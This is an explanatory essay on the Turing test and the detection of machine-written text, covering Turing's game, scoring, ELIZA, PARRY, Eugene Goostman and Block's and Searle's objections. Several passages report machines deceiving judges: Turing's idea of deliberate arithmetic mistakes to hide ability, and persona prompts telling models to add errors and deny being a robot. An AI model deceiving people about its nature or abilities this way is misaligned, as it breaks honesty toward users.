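# Typed conversation as a test of machine intelligence, and why machine-written text is hard to detect

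## What Turing proposed, and how such a test is scored

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with hidden parties and then says which of them is the machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950 as the "imitation game", and researchers and contest organisers have run versions of it ever since. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can now write fluent prose. As a result, examiners and survey researchers also have to judge whether a person or a machine wrote the answers they receive. The two main questions are whether passing the test shows that a machine is intelligent, and whether any person or program can tell who wrote a text.

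### The game and its typed channel

Turing (1950) opened *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* by asking whether machines can think. Answering that from the ordinary use of the words "machine" and "think" would require something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd, so he almost immediately replaced the question with a guessing game.

The game starts with three human players. A man and a woman sit apart from a judge, whom Turing called the "interrogator", as many papers still do. The judge knows the two only as X and Y and must say at the end which is the man. The man tries to make the judge answer wrongly. If the judge asks about his hair, for example, he might reply that it is shingled, with the longest strands about nine inches long. The woman tries to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to answer truthfully. She can add that she is the real woman,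 but this doesn't help, since the man can type the same. Turing then let a machine take the man's part.

Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. The man in his original game pretends to be a woman, so some commentators have concluded that the machine must too. The philosopher Jack Copeland thinks this unlikely, because later in the paper Turing gives the woman's part to a man. Copeland makes this argument in his introduction to the paper in the 2004 collection *The Essential Turing*. Modern experimenters generally have the machine imitate a person of either sex.

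Turing wanted the judge and players to communicate in typed text, ideally over a teleprinter (a typewriter that sends its text down a wire), so that tone of voice could not help the judge. The judge also may not see or touch the players. He thought this drew "a fairly sharp line" between physical and intellectual capacities. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh, and he did not want to penalise it for failing in beauty competitions, just as he would not penalise a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

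The judge can still ask about almost any subject. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The witness, Turing's term for a hidden party who answers the judge, pauses for about 30 seconds over the sum and gives 105,621 instead of the correct 105,721. Turing does not comment on the error, but later in the paper he considers the objection that a judge could always identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic. He replies that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes to hide its ability.

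Turing also had to explain why success in conversation should count as evidence of thinking. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in 1949 that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing answered that, by this standard, the only way to be sure another person thinks is to be that person, and that people instead adopt a "polite convention that everyone thinks". He compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner asks questions to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

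Turing conceded that a machine might fail the test even if it did something that deserved to be called thinking, because its way of thinking was so different from a man's. Copeland says that passing is arguably a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one, so it cannot serve as a definition. Turing himself said in a 1952 BBC radio discussion, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking," as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*.

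### The criterion and the forecast

Turing's criterion compares two games. Experimenters run the man-woman game many times and count how often judges get it wrong, then put the machine in the man's place and count again. The machine does well if judges err as often with it as they did with the man. If men deceive the judge in 40 games out of 100, the machine must do so in 40 as well. The passing score therefore depends on how often men deceive the judge, which experimenters can learn only by running the man-woman game.

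Experimenters rarely include the man-woman game. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues did in *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2026), and they maintain that Turing specified neither 50% nor 70% as a benchmark. They follow Copeland, who treats the man-woman game as part of the scoring, rather than Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who called it a red herring. Their support for Copeland is not quite independent, since one of Temtsin's co-authors, Proudfoot, is a colleague of Copeland's. But the passage they rely on is plain enough. Turing asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" when a machine plays as in the man-woman game, and he wrote that this and its companion question replace the question whether machines can think.

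The better-known figures, five minutes and 70%, come from a different passage. There Turing forecast that in about fifty years, around 2000, programmers would be able to make a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (some 125 megabytes) play the game well. An average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of a right identification after five minutes, so the machine would fool the judge at least three times in ten. *The Turing Test*, Oppy and Dowe's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, stresses that these figures are part of Turing's prediction and that the test itself can use other times and percentages.

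In the 1952 discussion, Turing sounded much less hopeful. He expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts are consistent if he saw a 30% success rate after five minutes as a milestone on the way to passing.

A machine that fools judges in 35 games out of 100, where men fool them in 40, would meet Turing's forecast but fail his criterion. The organisers of a 2014 contest nevertheless announced a pass based on the forecast. Five minutes has also become the customary length of a game, although Turing prescribed no length.

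### One witness or two

In the 1950 game, a three-party test, the judge questions two witnesses, a human and a machine, and picks the human. In a two-party test, the judge questions one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. Turing also described this simpler form, in the BBC discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (Turing and Braithwaite, 1952). There, a jury replaces the single judge and sometimes questions a real man instead of a machine. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. According to Proudfoot in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing saw a weakness in this form, because jurors afraid of being fooled might answer "machine" every time without proper thought.

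This weakness makes two-party scores hard to interpret. A suspicious judge pushes the machine's score towards zero and a trusting one pushes it towards 100%, whatever the machine types. A score above 50% also does not necessarily mean that the machine does as well as people. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2024) found that judges took the language model GPT-4 for a human in 54% of conversations, but took actual humans for humans in 67%.

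In a three-party test, the judge must pick one of the other two parties as the human, so they cannot give both the same verdict. The usual score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would give the machine a win rate of 50%, so experimenters commonly say that a machine passes when judges do no better than chance.

A result "no better than chance" can be misleading, because a small experiment can miss a large difference. If a machine wins 6 games out of 20, the experimenters cannot rule out guessing by the usual 5% standard, even though the machine lost more than two thirds of its games. Judges who tossed a coin would produce a result that low or lower about 6% of the time. The same win rate over 200 games would rule out guessing. Inattentive judges can also produce a win rate of 50%, so Jones and Bergen also test a simple chatbot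 from the 1960s. If judges catch the weak program and miss the strong one, carelessness is a poor explanation for the result.

A win rate can also rise well above 50%. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) treats a machine that outperforms humans as a sign that the experimenters ran the test incorrectly. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) explains instead that judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people write, and a machine may fit that idea better than the human witness does. This explanation seems right. Still, a machine that wins 80 games in 100 is not strictly indistinguishable from people, because the judges are responding to a real difference but mistaking which witness is human.

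The three-party form is usually harder for the machine. According to Jones and Bergen, this is because the judge can compare the machine with a real person instead of a mental picture of one, and knows that exactly one of the two is human. The human witness can also try to help the judge, as the woman does in Turing's game. A time limit gives the machine one advantage, though, because the judge has to split the time between two conversations and so asks each witness fewer questions, as Temtsin and colleagues point out.

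Rahimov and colleagues tried to measure the difference by testing the same models in both settings. In the simple version, the judge had one chat window for two minutes. In the enhanced version, the judge had two windows for five minutes, and both the judge and the human witness earned a 50-cent bonus if the judge got it right. An off-the-shelf language model passed the simple version and failed the enhanced one. The second window probably helped the judges, but the extra three minutes and the bonus may have helped too, and the study can't separate these effects.

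### How a language model takes part

Most machine witnesses today are language models, which process text as tokens, chunks that are often several letters long. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one such as "shingled" may break into two or three. In training, the program predicts each next token in a vast amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers to predict better. Developers then train it further on feedback about its answers. To write a reply, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, usually partly at random, and adds it to the text. It repeats this step until it picks a token that ends the message. It can get questions about spelling wrong partly because its input consists of tokens rather than letters.

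For each reply in a Turing test, the model receives the experimenters' written instructions, called a prompt, followed by the conversation so far. A persona prompt specifies which human character the model should play and how it should write. Jones and Bergen's 2026 prompt described an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Temtsin and colleagues told their model that it was a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and instructed it to make frequent human-style grammatical errors and to deny being a robot in a single sentence. Experimenters may also briefly delay each message, because the model would otherwise reply faster than anyone can type.

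Rahimov and colleagues object to such additions because they test deception strategies more than the program's own ability to converse. But in 1952 Turing allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", and a persona prompt seems to be one of these. A pass is then the result of both the model and a prompt written by people.

### Two kinds of error, and two questions

A judge makes a false positive by labelling human text as machine-written, and a false negative by labelling machine text as human. The same terms apply to detectors, which are programs that estimate whether a machine wrote a text. In Jones and Bergen's two-party experiment, judges made false positives when they took a third of the human witnesses for machines, and a false negative each time they took GPT-4 for a person. A judge can always reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. For example,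 a judge who never answers "machine" makes no false positives but makes a false negative on every machine text. The three-party test prevents this trade-off, because a judge who picks the wrong witness makes both errors at once.

Neither error rate measures how clever the machine is, and the two errors also have different consequences. In an examination, a false positive means that an honest student is accused, while a false negative means that a student gets a grade for work they did not do.

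An invented exchange shows how different the two questions can be. A judge tells both witnesses that a five-metre ladder leans against a wall with its foot one metre out, and asks what happens to the top if somebody drags the foot out to two metres. X replies after three seconds that the top slides down by about 32 centimetres, from 4.90 metres to 4.58. Y takes half a minute and types "goes down a bit i guess? dont make me do maths". The judge correctly names X as the machine.

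X gave the better answer but lost the game. The judge correctly identified it as the machine by its speed and precision, which hardly count against its intelligence. If the experimenters add a persona prompt and the same program types something like Y's reply, it may well win the next game while showing the judge less of what it can do.

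## Simple programs that passed for people: ELIZA, PARRY and Eugene Goostman

Decades before language models, some people mistook much simpler programs for humans. The best known are ELIZA, PARRY and Eugene Goostman. All three matched words in a message to replies that their programmers had largely written in advance. Critics of the Turing test cite them as evidence that it measures how gullible the judges are.

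### ELIZA and the therapist's role

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA in the mid-1960s. The program takes its rules from a separate file called a script. The most famous script, DOCTOR, makes it reply roughly as a Rogerian psychotherapist would, mostly by turning the user's statements into questions.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, works through the sentence "It seems that you hate me". The program handles it in four steps:

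1. It scans the sentence from left to right for words on its keyword list and finds "you". If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank takes priority.
2. It tries the templates that belong to "you", one after another. One template fits any sentence in which "me" comes somewhere after "you". It cuts this sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me".
3. A rule attached to the template throws away the first part and puts the third part, "hate", into a stock phrase.
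4. The program prints "WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I HATE YOU".

Weizenbaum simplified the order of the steps a little. *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) explains that in the original script the program swaps the pronouns first, so its templates have to match "It seems that I hate you", but the reply is the same.

The program never uses the meaning of "hate". If a user types "It seems that you zorble me", the same rule produces "What makes you think I zorble you". If the user leaves out "me", the template doesn't match and the program tries the next one. The last template matches any sentence containing "you".

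When the program finds no keyword, it prints a vague remark or returns to something the user typed earlier. Near the start of Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user says that their boyfriend made them come in. When the user later types only "Bullies", ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making them come in. The program had only stored the earlier phrase for use when it found no keyword, though a reader may take the question for a therapist's insight. The sample seems to be genuine. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) reports that the original code, run with the 1966 script, reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

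Weizenbaum chose a therapist because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the request has a purpose and credits the therapist with knowledge and insight, rather than concluding that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum pointed out that in ELIZA's case, the user supplies the purpose, knowledge and insight.

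*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) quotes Weizenbaum's remark that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. Weizenbaum called this a striking form of Turing's test and asked what experimental design would make it more rigorous, but he gave no figures. Other users wanted privacy so that they could confide in the program, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Researchers now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to attribute human characteristics to even very simple programs. The effect persisted in the 2024 experiment by Jones and Bergen, where 22% of the judges who questioned ELIZA took it for a person.

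Shrager argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret a machine's replies, and that he was wary of the illusion from the start. In a caustic 1962 magazine article, Weizenbaum had proposed measuring the success of an "artificially intelligent" program's author as the percentage of observers fooled multiplied by the time they take to catch on. Later contests counted the people fooled but usually limited conversations to a few minutes.

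### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues at Stanford wrote PARRY, a program that imitated a paranoid patient. *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how it worked. PARRY looked for words and phrases that marked a message as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, and adjusted three numbers that stood for fear, anger and mistrust. Insults raised anger, threats raised fear, and both raised mistrust. The program then picked a prepared reply to suit the message, the topic and the three levels. If it recognised nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, kept to the topic or introduced a new one.

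Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real paranoid patient and PARRY by teletype. To avoid irrelevant questions, Colby and Hilf did not tell them that one of the two was a program. They then sent pairs of transcripts, one of each kind, to 100 other psychiatrists and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51%) were right. Colby and Hilf repeated the test with 100 computer scientists, who might know better what a program could do. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48%) were right. Some later accounts, including the website History of Information's, wrongly attribute the 48% result to the psychiatrists.

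Both results are close to the 50% expected from guessing, but 41 answers is a small sample. Colby and Hilf calculated that the share of all psychiatrists who could tell the two apart might be anywhere from about 36% to 66%.

PARRY's simulated paranoia could excuse almost any bad reply. Colby's chapter *Validation* (1974) includes comments that psychiatrists recorded during their interviews. When PARRY answered a question about the underworld with another question, one psychiatrist called this evasiveness and said it was common with paranoia. Two exchanges later, PARRY's reply did not follow from the question, and the same psychiatrist suggested that the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. A human assistant also corrected the psychiatrists' spelling mistakes before their messages reached PARRY, which could not handle misspellings.

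Colby then tested how much the program's machinery contributed. He made a version of PARRY that chose its replies at random, regardless of what the interviewer typed, and sent transcripts to 200 psychiatrists. Of the 69 who answered, 34 (49%) correctly identified the program. Colby concluded that a test is probably weak if a random program can pass it. He learned far more by asking psychiatrists to rate the replies on particular scales. They rated the random version much higher than real patients for bizarreness, thought disorder and failure to understand language. They had noticed something wrong with the replies, but apparently took it for a symptom.

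In a published parody of the PARRY experiment, Weizenbaum announced a program that simulated an autistic child by not responding at all. He added that it would run on a typewriter with no computer attached.

### The Loebner Prize

Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, founded an annual contest for conversation programs. The first was held at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, a referee at that first contest, gives a detailed and unfriendly account of it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

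The organisers knew that no program of the time could pass for a person in an open conversation, so they made the test easier. Each witness, human or machine, had a single topic. The judges had to keep to that topic and talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". The organisers recruited the ten judges through a newspaper advertisement and chose people with no special expertise in computer science. Each judge ranked the witnesses from least to most human and drew a line between those they thought were machines and those they thought were people. The program ranked most human on average won $1,500.

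Equipment failures left only two human witnesses alongside the six programs, and each conversation lasted about seven minutes instead of fifteen. On average the judges ranked both humans above every program, but five of the ten judges took the winning program for a human. Its author, Joseph Weintraub, had chosen "whimsical conversation" as its topic, so a reply that made no sense could still pass as whimsy. Three judges took one of the humans, Cynthia Clay, for a computer, at least one of them because she knew more about Shakespeare than the judge thought any human could.

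Weintraub gave his program a character whose failings would hide its own, a trick Shieber calls "PARRY's finesse." After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked the program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, and then asking the same question several times, but the rules forbade both.

Shieber's first main criticism was that a restricted test is no longer evidence of intelligence, because Turing chose conversation for its open-endedness. His second was that a prize only helps a field when the goal is just beyond current technology. His example of a successful prize was the Kremer prize for human-powered flight, which Henry Kremer established in 1959 and a team won in 1977. He then imagined a yearly flying prize that began in 1492, whose first winner has springs on his shoes. Because the next contest is only a year away,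 everybody builds bigger springs instead of studying wings.

Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that people had discussed the Turing test for decades but nobody had held one. He argued that primitive winners would encourage others to enter, and that an annual prize would give contestants time for long-term work. He added that even research on springs might have been useful, since Mozart complained of a sore backside after a coach ride to Vienna in 1781.

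Shieber's argument seems stronger about time. A team that spent ten years building wings would lose every contest to teams with better springs until it finished. The organisers later dropped the topic restriction, and Loebner asked critics in a 2003 letter to Salon how his contest still differed from Turing's. But programs that used PARRY's trick kept winning. According to *Human-Computer Conversation*, the 1998 winner's character was a 14-year-old girl marooned on a desert island. The language models that now do well in Turing tests came from research outside the contest.

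The best program each year received a bronze medal. Loebner reserved a silver medal for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation, and a gold medal for one that could also handle sound and pictures. Loebner (2001) recalled in an e-mail that he added the audio-visual requirement after the whole original prize committee had resigned. No program had won silver or gold when the contest ended in 2019.

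### Eugene Goostman

In June 2014 the University of Reading held a contest at the Royal Society in London and announced that a program had passed the Turing test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, played a 13-year-old boy from Odessa in Ukraine. Its lead developer, Vladimir Veselov, said the boy could claim to know anything, but his age made gaps in his knowledge reasonable. His foreign background also excused odd English.

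The University of Reading said in its press release, *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time in five-minute conversations. This criterion uses Turing's forecast for the year 2000 as a pass mark. The university reported that Goostman had convinced 33% of the 30 judges that it was human.

The organisers' own paper, *Can machines think?* (Warwick and Shah, 2015), does not support that last statement. It prints the ten conversations behind the 33%. Six of the ten judges marked Goostman as human, and the other four marked it "unsure". Warwick and Shah count all ten because Turing's forecast concerns judges who fail to make "the right identification", and an unsure judge has not made one. That is a defensible reading, but only 20% of the judges were convinced that Goostman was human. If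 one fewer judge had failed to identify the program, it would have scored exactly 30% and not passed the organisers' threshold.

Each judge talked to Goostman and a person at the same time, as in a three-party test, but did not have to choose which one was human. Four judges marked both as human. Only two marked Goostman as human and the person as a machine, which would be a clear win for Goostman in a three-party test. Another judge marked the person as a machine and was unsure about Goostman.

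Warwick and Shah think that Goostman did well by taking control of the conversation. It kept asking judges about their work or where they lived, and so had fewer questions to answer. When one judge, an expert on robotics, asked its weight, it typed that its grandfather had taught it not to give out such information. The judge still marked it as human. Goostman also had little competition from the human witnesses, whose answers were often short and dull. The organisers had told them to be themselves and offered no reward for convincing the judge.

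Direct questions quickly exposed Goostman as a program. Shieber's blog post *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014) quotes a conversation between Goostman and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson asked whether a shoebox or Mount Everest is bigger, and the program replied that it couldn't make a choice right now. It said a camel has "something between 2 and 4" legs, and later gave the same answer for an ant.

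### Gullible judges or weak tests

These cases support the objection that people are too easily fooled for the test to measure intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block, another referee at the 1991 contest, had already criticised the test for relying on the ability to fool people. Colby's random program is perhaps the best evidence for this objection, since its replies had nothing to do with the questions.

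Defenders of the test answer that none of these programs faced the test Turing described. An anonymous reviewer quoted by Shieber says a meaningful test requires unlimited subjects, unlimited time, interaction, and a judge who knows that one witness is a machine. The people who questioned PARRY did not know they might be talking to a program, and those who had to identify it could not ask it anything. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if experts in both psychiatry and computing conducted the interviews. The 1991 rules banned the questions most likely to expose a program. The 2014 judges had to divide five minutes between two witnesses on a system that was often slow, and one judge estimated that this might allow only four or five exchanges with each.

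The two-party form may also make it easier for programs to pass. The Reading team tried both forms in 2012, and Shah (2014), in *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*, reports that three-party games were harder for the machines. But the two-party form can't explain PARRY's success, because Colby's readers could compare its transcript with a real patient's and still did no better than chance.

The defence is also less convincing for Goostman. The 2014 judges knew that one witness in each pair was a machine, and they could ask about anything within the bounds of courtesy. In three of the ten published conversations, they talked to Goostman about the weather. Five minutes would have been enough to ask a question like Aaronson's, which takes a few seconds to type. Longer games and open topics only help if judges ask hard questions.

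## A machine that only looks up its answers: Ned Block's objection and the replies

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that a machine that answered everything sensibly might still not be thinking, even if the judges asked hard questions and nobody could fool them. He imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation in advance and looks up its replies. Nobody could build it, but his argument doesn't depend on building it, because he is challenging the idea that intelligence is just the ability to converse sensibly, which would make passing the test part of the definition of intelligence. Several replies to Block defend the weaker claim that passing is good evidence of intelligence.

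### A definition without a judge

Block uses "intelligent" to mean having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than others. The crudest definition based on the test is that anything that passes is intelligent. Under that definition the test can't be wrong, so it makes no sense to ask whether a machine passed by luck or failed for an irrelevant reason. Intelligence would also depend on who the judges are. Simple programs such as ELIZA fool some judges, while a good judge might fail a truly intelligent machine after recognising what Block calls its "machinish" style.

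Block therefore improves the definition before he attacks it. He drops the judge and assumes for the sake of argument that someone can specify what makes a reply sensible. Intelligence is then the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be", so the machine must also be able to handle questions that nobody happens to ask. Because the definition requires only a capacity, a paralysed person who can't type can still count as intelligent, and so can a clever machine that believes it has nothing to gain by acting clever.

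This version also escapes a standard objection to behaviourism, the view that having a mental state is a matter of how one behaves or would behave. The objection is that a good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, so pain can't just be pain behaviour. It is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without having it, but Block designed his machine to do so.

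### The machine and the argument

Block assumes a test that lasts an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, and English has a finite number of words, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though enormous. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list them all and keep those in which one party's replies are sensible. To make the replies sound like one person's, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

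When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge answers, and the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types the fourth. This continues for the whole hour. The programmers have also stored suitable replies for a judge who says "Let's see you talk nonsense". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy, two founders of computer science, had already sketched such a machine in 1956.

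The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine has the capacity, because it holds a sensible reply for every conversation that fits into the hour.
3. The machine is not intelligent. It only matches text and prints the next line, and Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster".
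4. So intelligence is not that capacity, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about.

Block defends the third premise with a story about chess. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, playing black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board, so the two are in effect playing each other. Anyone who learns this will stop taking the games as evidence that Jones is a genius. In the same way, if the machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it.

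Block does not think this applies to every machine that people program. He thinks that if programmers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the resulting intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents. The lookup machine is different because its programmers wrote each line themselves. But his argument does not depend on their authorship, since he thinks a machine with the same contents would be just as unintelligent if it came into existence by a cosmic accident.

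Block says the machine's processing lacks a certain "richness". He admits he can't say much about what richness is, but argues that he doesn't have to. If somebody's definition of life implied that paper clips are alive, we could reject it without having a better one. He also doesn't require an intelligent being to work as people do. If friendly Martians turned out to have quite different mental machinery, he would call it chauvinism to deny them intelligence.

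The programmers have to know in advance that the test will last an hour, which may seem like cheating. Block answers that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years.

### How large the machine would be

Block estimates how many conversations the machine would have to store. He starts from an old estimate that there are 10^30 grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. If an hour's conversation contains 100 such sentences, there are 10^1500 possible conversations.

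A simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion. Suppose that at each point in a conversation ten words could sensibly come next. Two words then allow 100 possibilities, three words allow 1,000, and a conversation of 1,000 words allows 10^1000. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole conversation, there would be too few atoms to store every possible conversation longer than about 80 words.

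The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each remark. The number of possible conversations would then depend only on the judge's words, but if the judge types half of the 1,000 words, there would still be 10^500 of them.

Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible. A definition has to fit every conceivable case, so one conceivable counterexample refutes it, even if the example is physically impossible. He adds, more playfully, that matter might be infinitely divisible in some part of the universe, and the tapes could then fit into a space the size of a human head.

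Block also suggests that a more practical machine might manage with a much smaller store of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's, if it only had to do as well as most people. His original machine replies perfectly, but people misread questions, get bored and complain about the test.

### Passing as evidence

Block's argument refutes the definition, but whether it also undermines passing the test as evidence of intelligence is a separate question. The best reply on that question comes from Stuart Shieber, the critic of the Loebner Prize. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) says critics of the test think intelligence is like a cold, which a boy can fake to stay home from school because it has a hidden cause that he may not have. Defenders think it is like fluency in Italian, which somebody who has chatted perfectly for an hour can't be faking, because speaking like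 that is what fluency is.

Shieber concedes that Block's machine is logically possible. He then asks whether a conversation can show that a particular machine doesn't work that way, and borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. In such a proof, one party questions another until the chance of accepting a false claim is negligible.

In one example, somebody claims that two large networks of points and lines are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The questioner secretly picks one, scrambles its labels and asks which it is. If the networks differ, a powerful enough computer can always tell. If they are the same, it can only guess, and it will be right half the time. The chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. The questioner has no deductive proof but can make the remaining doubt as small as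 they like by repeating the test.

Shieber applies this reasoning to conversation. Suppose a machine can reply sensibly to no more than half of all possible series of remarks. If the judge tries 100 of them at random, the machine has less than one chance in 500 of replying sensibly to more than three quarters. With 1,000 tries, the chance is less than one in 10^27. So a judge can learn a great deal from a sample of conversations about the ones they didn't try.

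A machine that works by lookup needs a stored reply for each of those possible conversations, and each further bit of text from the judge doubles their number. Shieber therefore estimates how much information the universe could hold. He deliberately overestimates by assuming one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across, which gives 10^184 bits, and then rounds up to 10^200. About 670 bits of text from the judge would exceed that limit. English carries roughly one bit per letter, so 670 bits is about 670 letters, or 140 words. People speak that many words in under a minute, though a judge who types 40 words a minute would need three and a half minutes.

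The result hardly depends on the estimate of the universe's storage capacity. Tighter estimates, 10^120 or 10^90 bits, make the necessary test even shorter. If Shieber's figure were too low by a factor of 10^1000, a test of 800 words would still be long enough. The limit of 10^120 bits also holds no matter how finely matter can be divided, so it rules out Block's head-sized tapes.

Block had anticipated this kind of reply. He says that anyone who redefines intelligence as sensible conversation without an impossibly large memory has admitted that what goes on inside the machine matters. Shieber accepts this but points out that the judge can check the limit on memory from outside, by talking to the machine for long enough. Block seems right that passing the test can't be what intelligence means, and Shieber seems right that no machine that fits into the universe could keep passing by lookup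 alone.

Shieber's calculation assumes that the judge draws questions at random from everything a person could type. He thinks a judge who adapts each question to earlier answers could do even better. But many real judges do much worse. A fairly small table of remarks about the weather would cover a far larger share of the small talk that some judges made with Eugene Goostman than of all possible conversations. Shieber warns that a judge who sticks to topics the program handles well learns nothing about its general ability. A reader of the transcript is even worse off, since they can't know how the judge chose the questions.

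He also describes a six-line program that passes two Turing tests at once by sending each judge's messages to the other, much as Jones does with his chess moves. Passing is strong evidence only if the judge's questions are unpredictable and no hidden person is supplying the answers.

### A language model is not a lookup table

The same arithmetic applies to real programs. Jones and Bergen tested the language model LLaMa-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. At 16 bits each, they amount to about 6.5 × 10^12 bits. By Shieber's estimate, the judge's possible inputs outnumber those bits after about 43 bits of text, or about nine words. With ten possible choices for each word, 13 words allow 10^13 openings, which also exceeds the total. The model is therefore too small to be Block's table, whatever the size of the universe.

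This does not show what the model does instead. It may have stored many common exchanges almost word for word, and it may use shortcuts that work for small talk and fail elsewhere. It may also apply general methods that Block would accept as intelligence. Ruling out the simplest possible machine leaves a very wide range of others, and Block offers no way to measure their richness.

Shieber says he has answered only Block's argument and that some other argument against the test might succeed. Block sketches a candidate, a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body and types whatever that person would type. It stores no conversations, and it could continue for a decade as easily as for an hour. Block suspects that it would calculate what a thinker does without itself thinking. This example is much less convincing than the lookup machine, because the computer's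 processing is complex. Block calls the point only arguable, and he later told Shieber that a similar claim, about a robot that runs a description of someone's psychology, went too far.

### The Chinese Room

The philosopher John Searle raised an objection that doesn't depend on the size of the machine. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines a person who knows no Chinese in a closed room with a set of rules written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out the characters the rules prescribe, and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding the questions or the answers. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

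Searle's target was a position he called "strong AI". Harnad writes in *Minds, Machines and Searle* that its supporters are supposed to believe that the mind is a computer program, that the brain is irrelevant and that the Turing test is decisive.

The best-known answer is the systems reply. Its defenders argue that the person in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the written notes, and that the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person can understand English though no single brain cell does. Searle responds that the person could memorise the rules and do all the work in their head. The person would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can answer that the memorised program might understand things that the person running it does not.

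The philosopher William Lycan made a related point against an earlier example of Block's. A person shrunk to the size of a molecule inside a brain would see only particles bouncing about, and might find it absurd that they amounted to anyone's experience. Block grants that Lycan's example changes people's intuitions and that such intuitions are too easy to manipulate to be relied on alone.

Searle's conclusion is also much broader than Block's. Block objects to a machine whose processing is trivially simple and thinks that some symbol-handling systems would be intelligent, whereas Searle's argument applies to every program, however sophisticated. Shieber calls Searle's premise "too woolly to argue against". That is harsh, but Block's example is clearer, because anybody can see how little his machine does. It is much less obvious that nothing in Searle's room understands, because the program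 there must be complex enough to hold a real conversation in Chinese.

### Questions that only a human could answer

The psychologist Robert French raises almost the opposite objection. In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (1990), he accepts that anything able to pass would be intelligent, but argues that hardly anything except a human could pass, so the test is of little use for studying intelligence in general.

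He tells a story about an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there can't agree on a definition of flight, so they devise a test. They watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on radar screens, and the machine passes only if they can never tell the two apart. Bullets and soap bubbles fail, as they should, but so do helicopters, bats and albatrosses.

To show that the Turing test has the same fault, French proposes what he calls subcognitive questions, which depend on unconscious associations people build up over a lifetime. People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread", and a judge could time both witnesses on such pairs. If timing seems unfair, the judge can ask them to rate invented names instead. "Flugly" suits a child's teddy bear because it calls to mind "snugly" and "cuddly", but it would be a poor surname for a glamorous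 film star. The judge asks a sample of people the same questions beforehand, then picks as human the witness whose ratings are closer to their average. French thinks a computer would always lose unless it had experienced the world as people do, including falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries.

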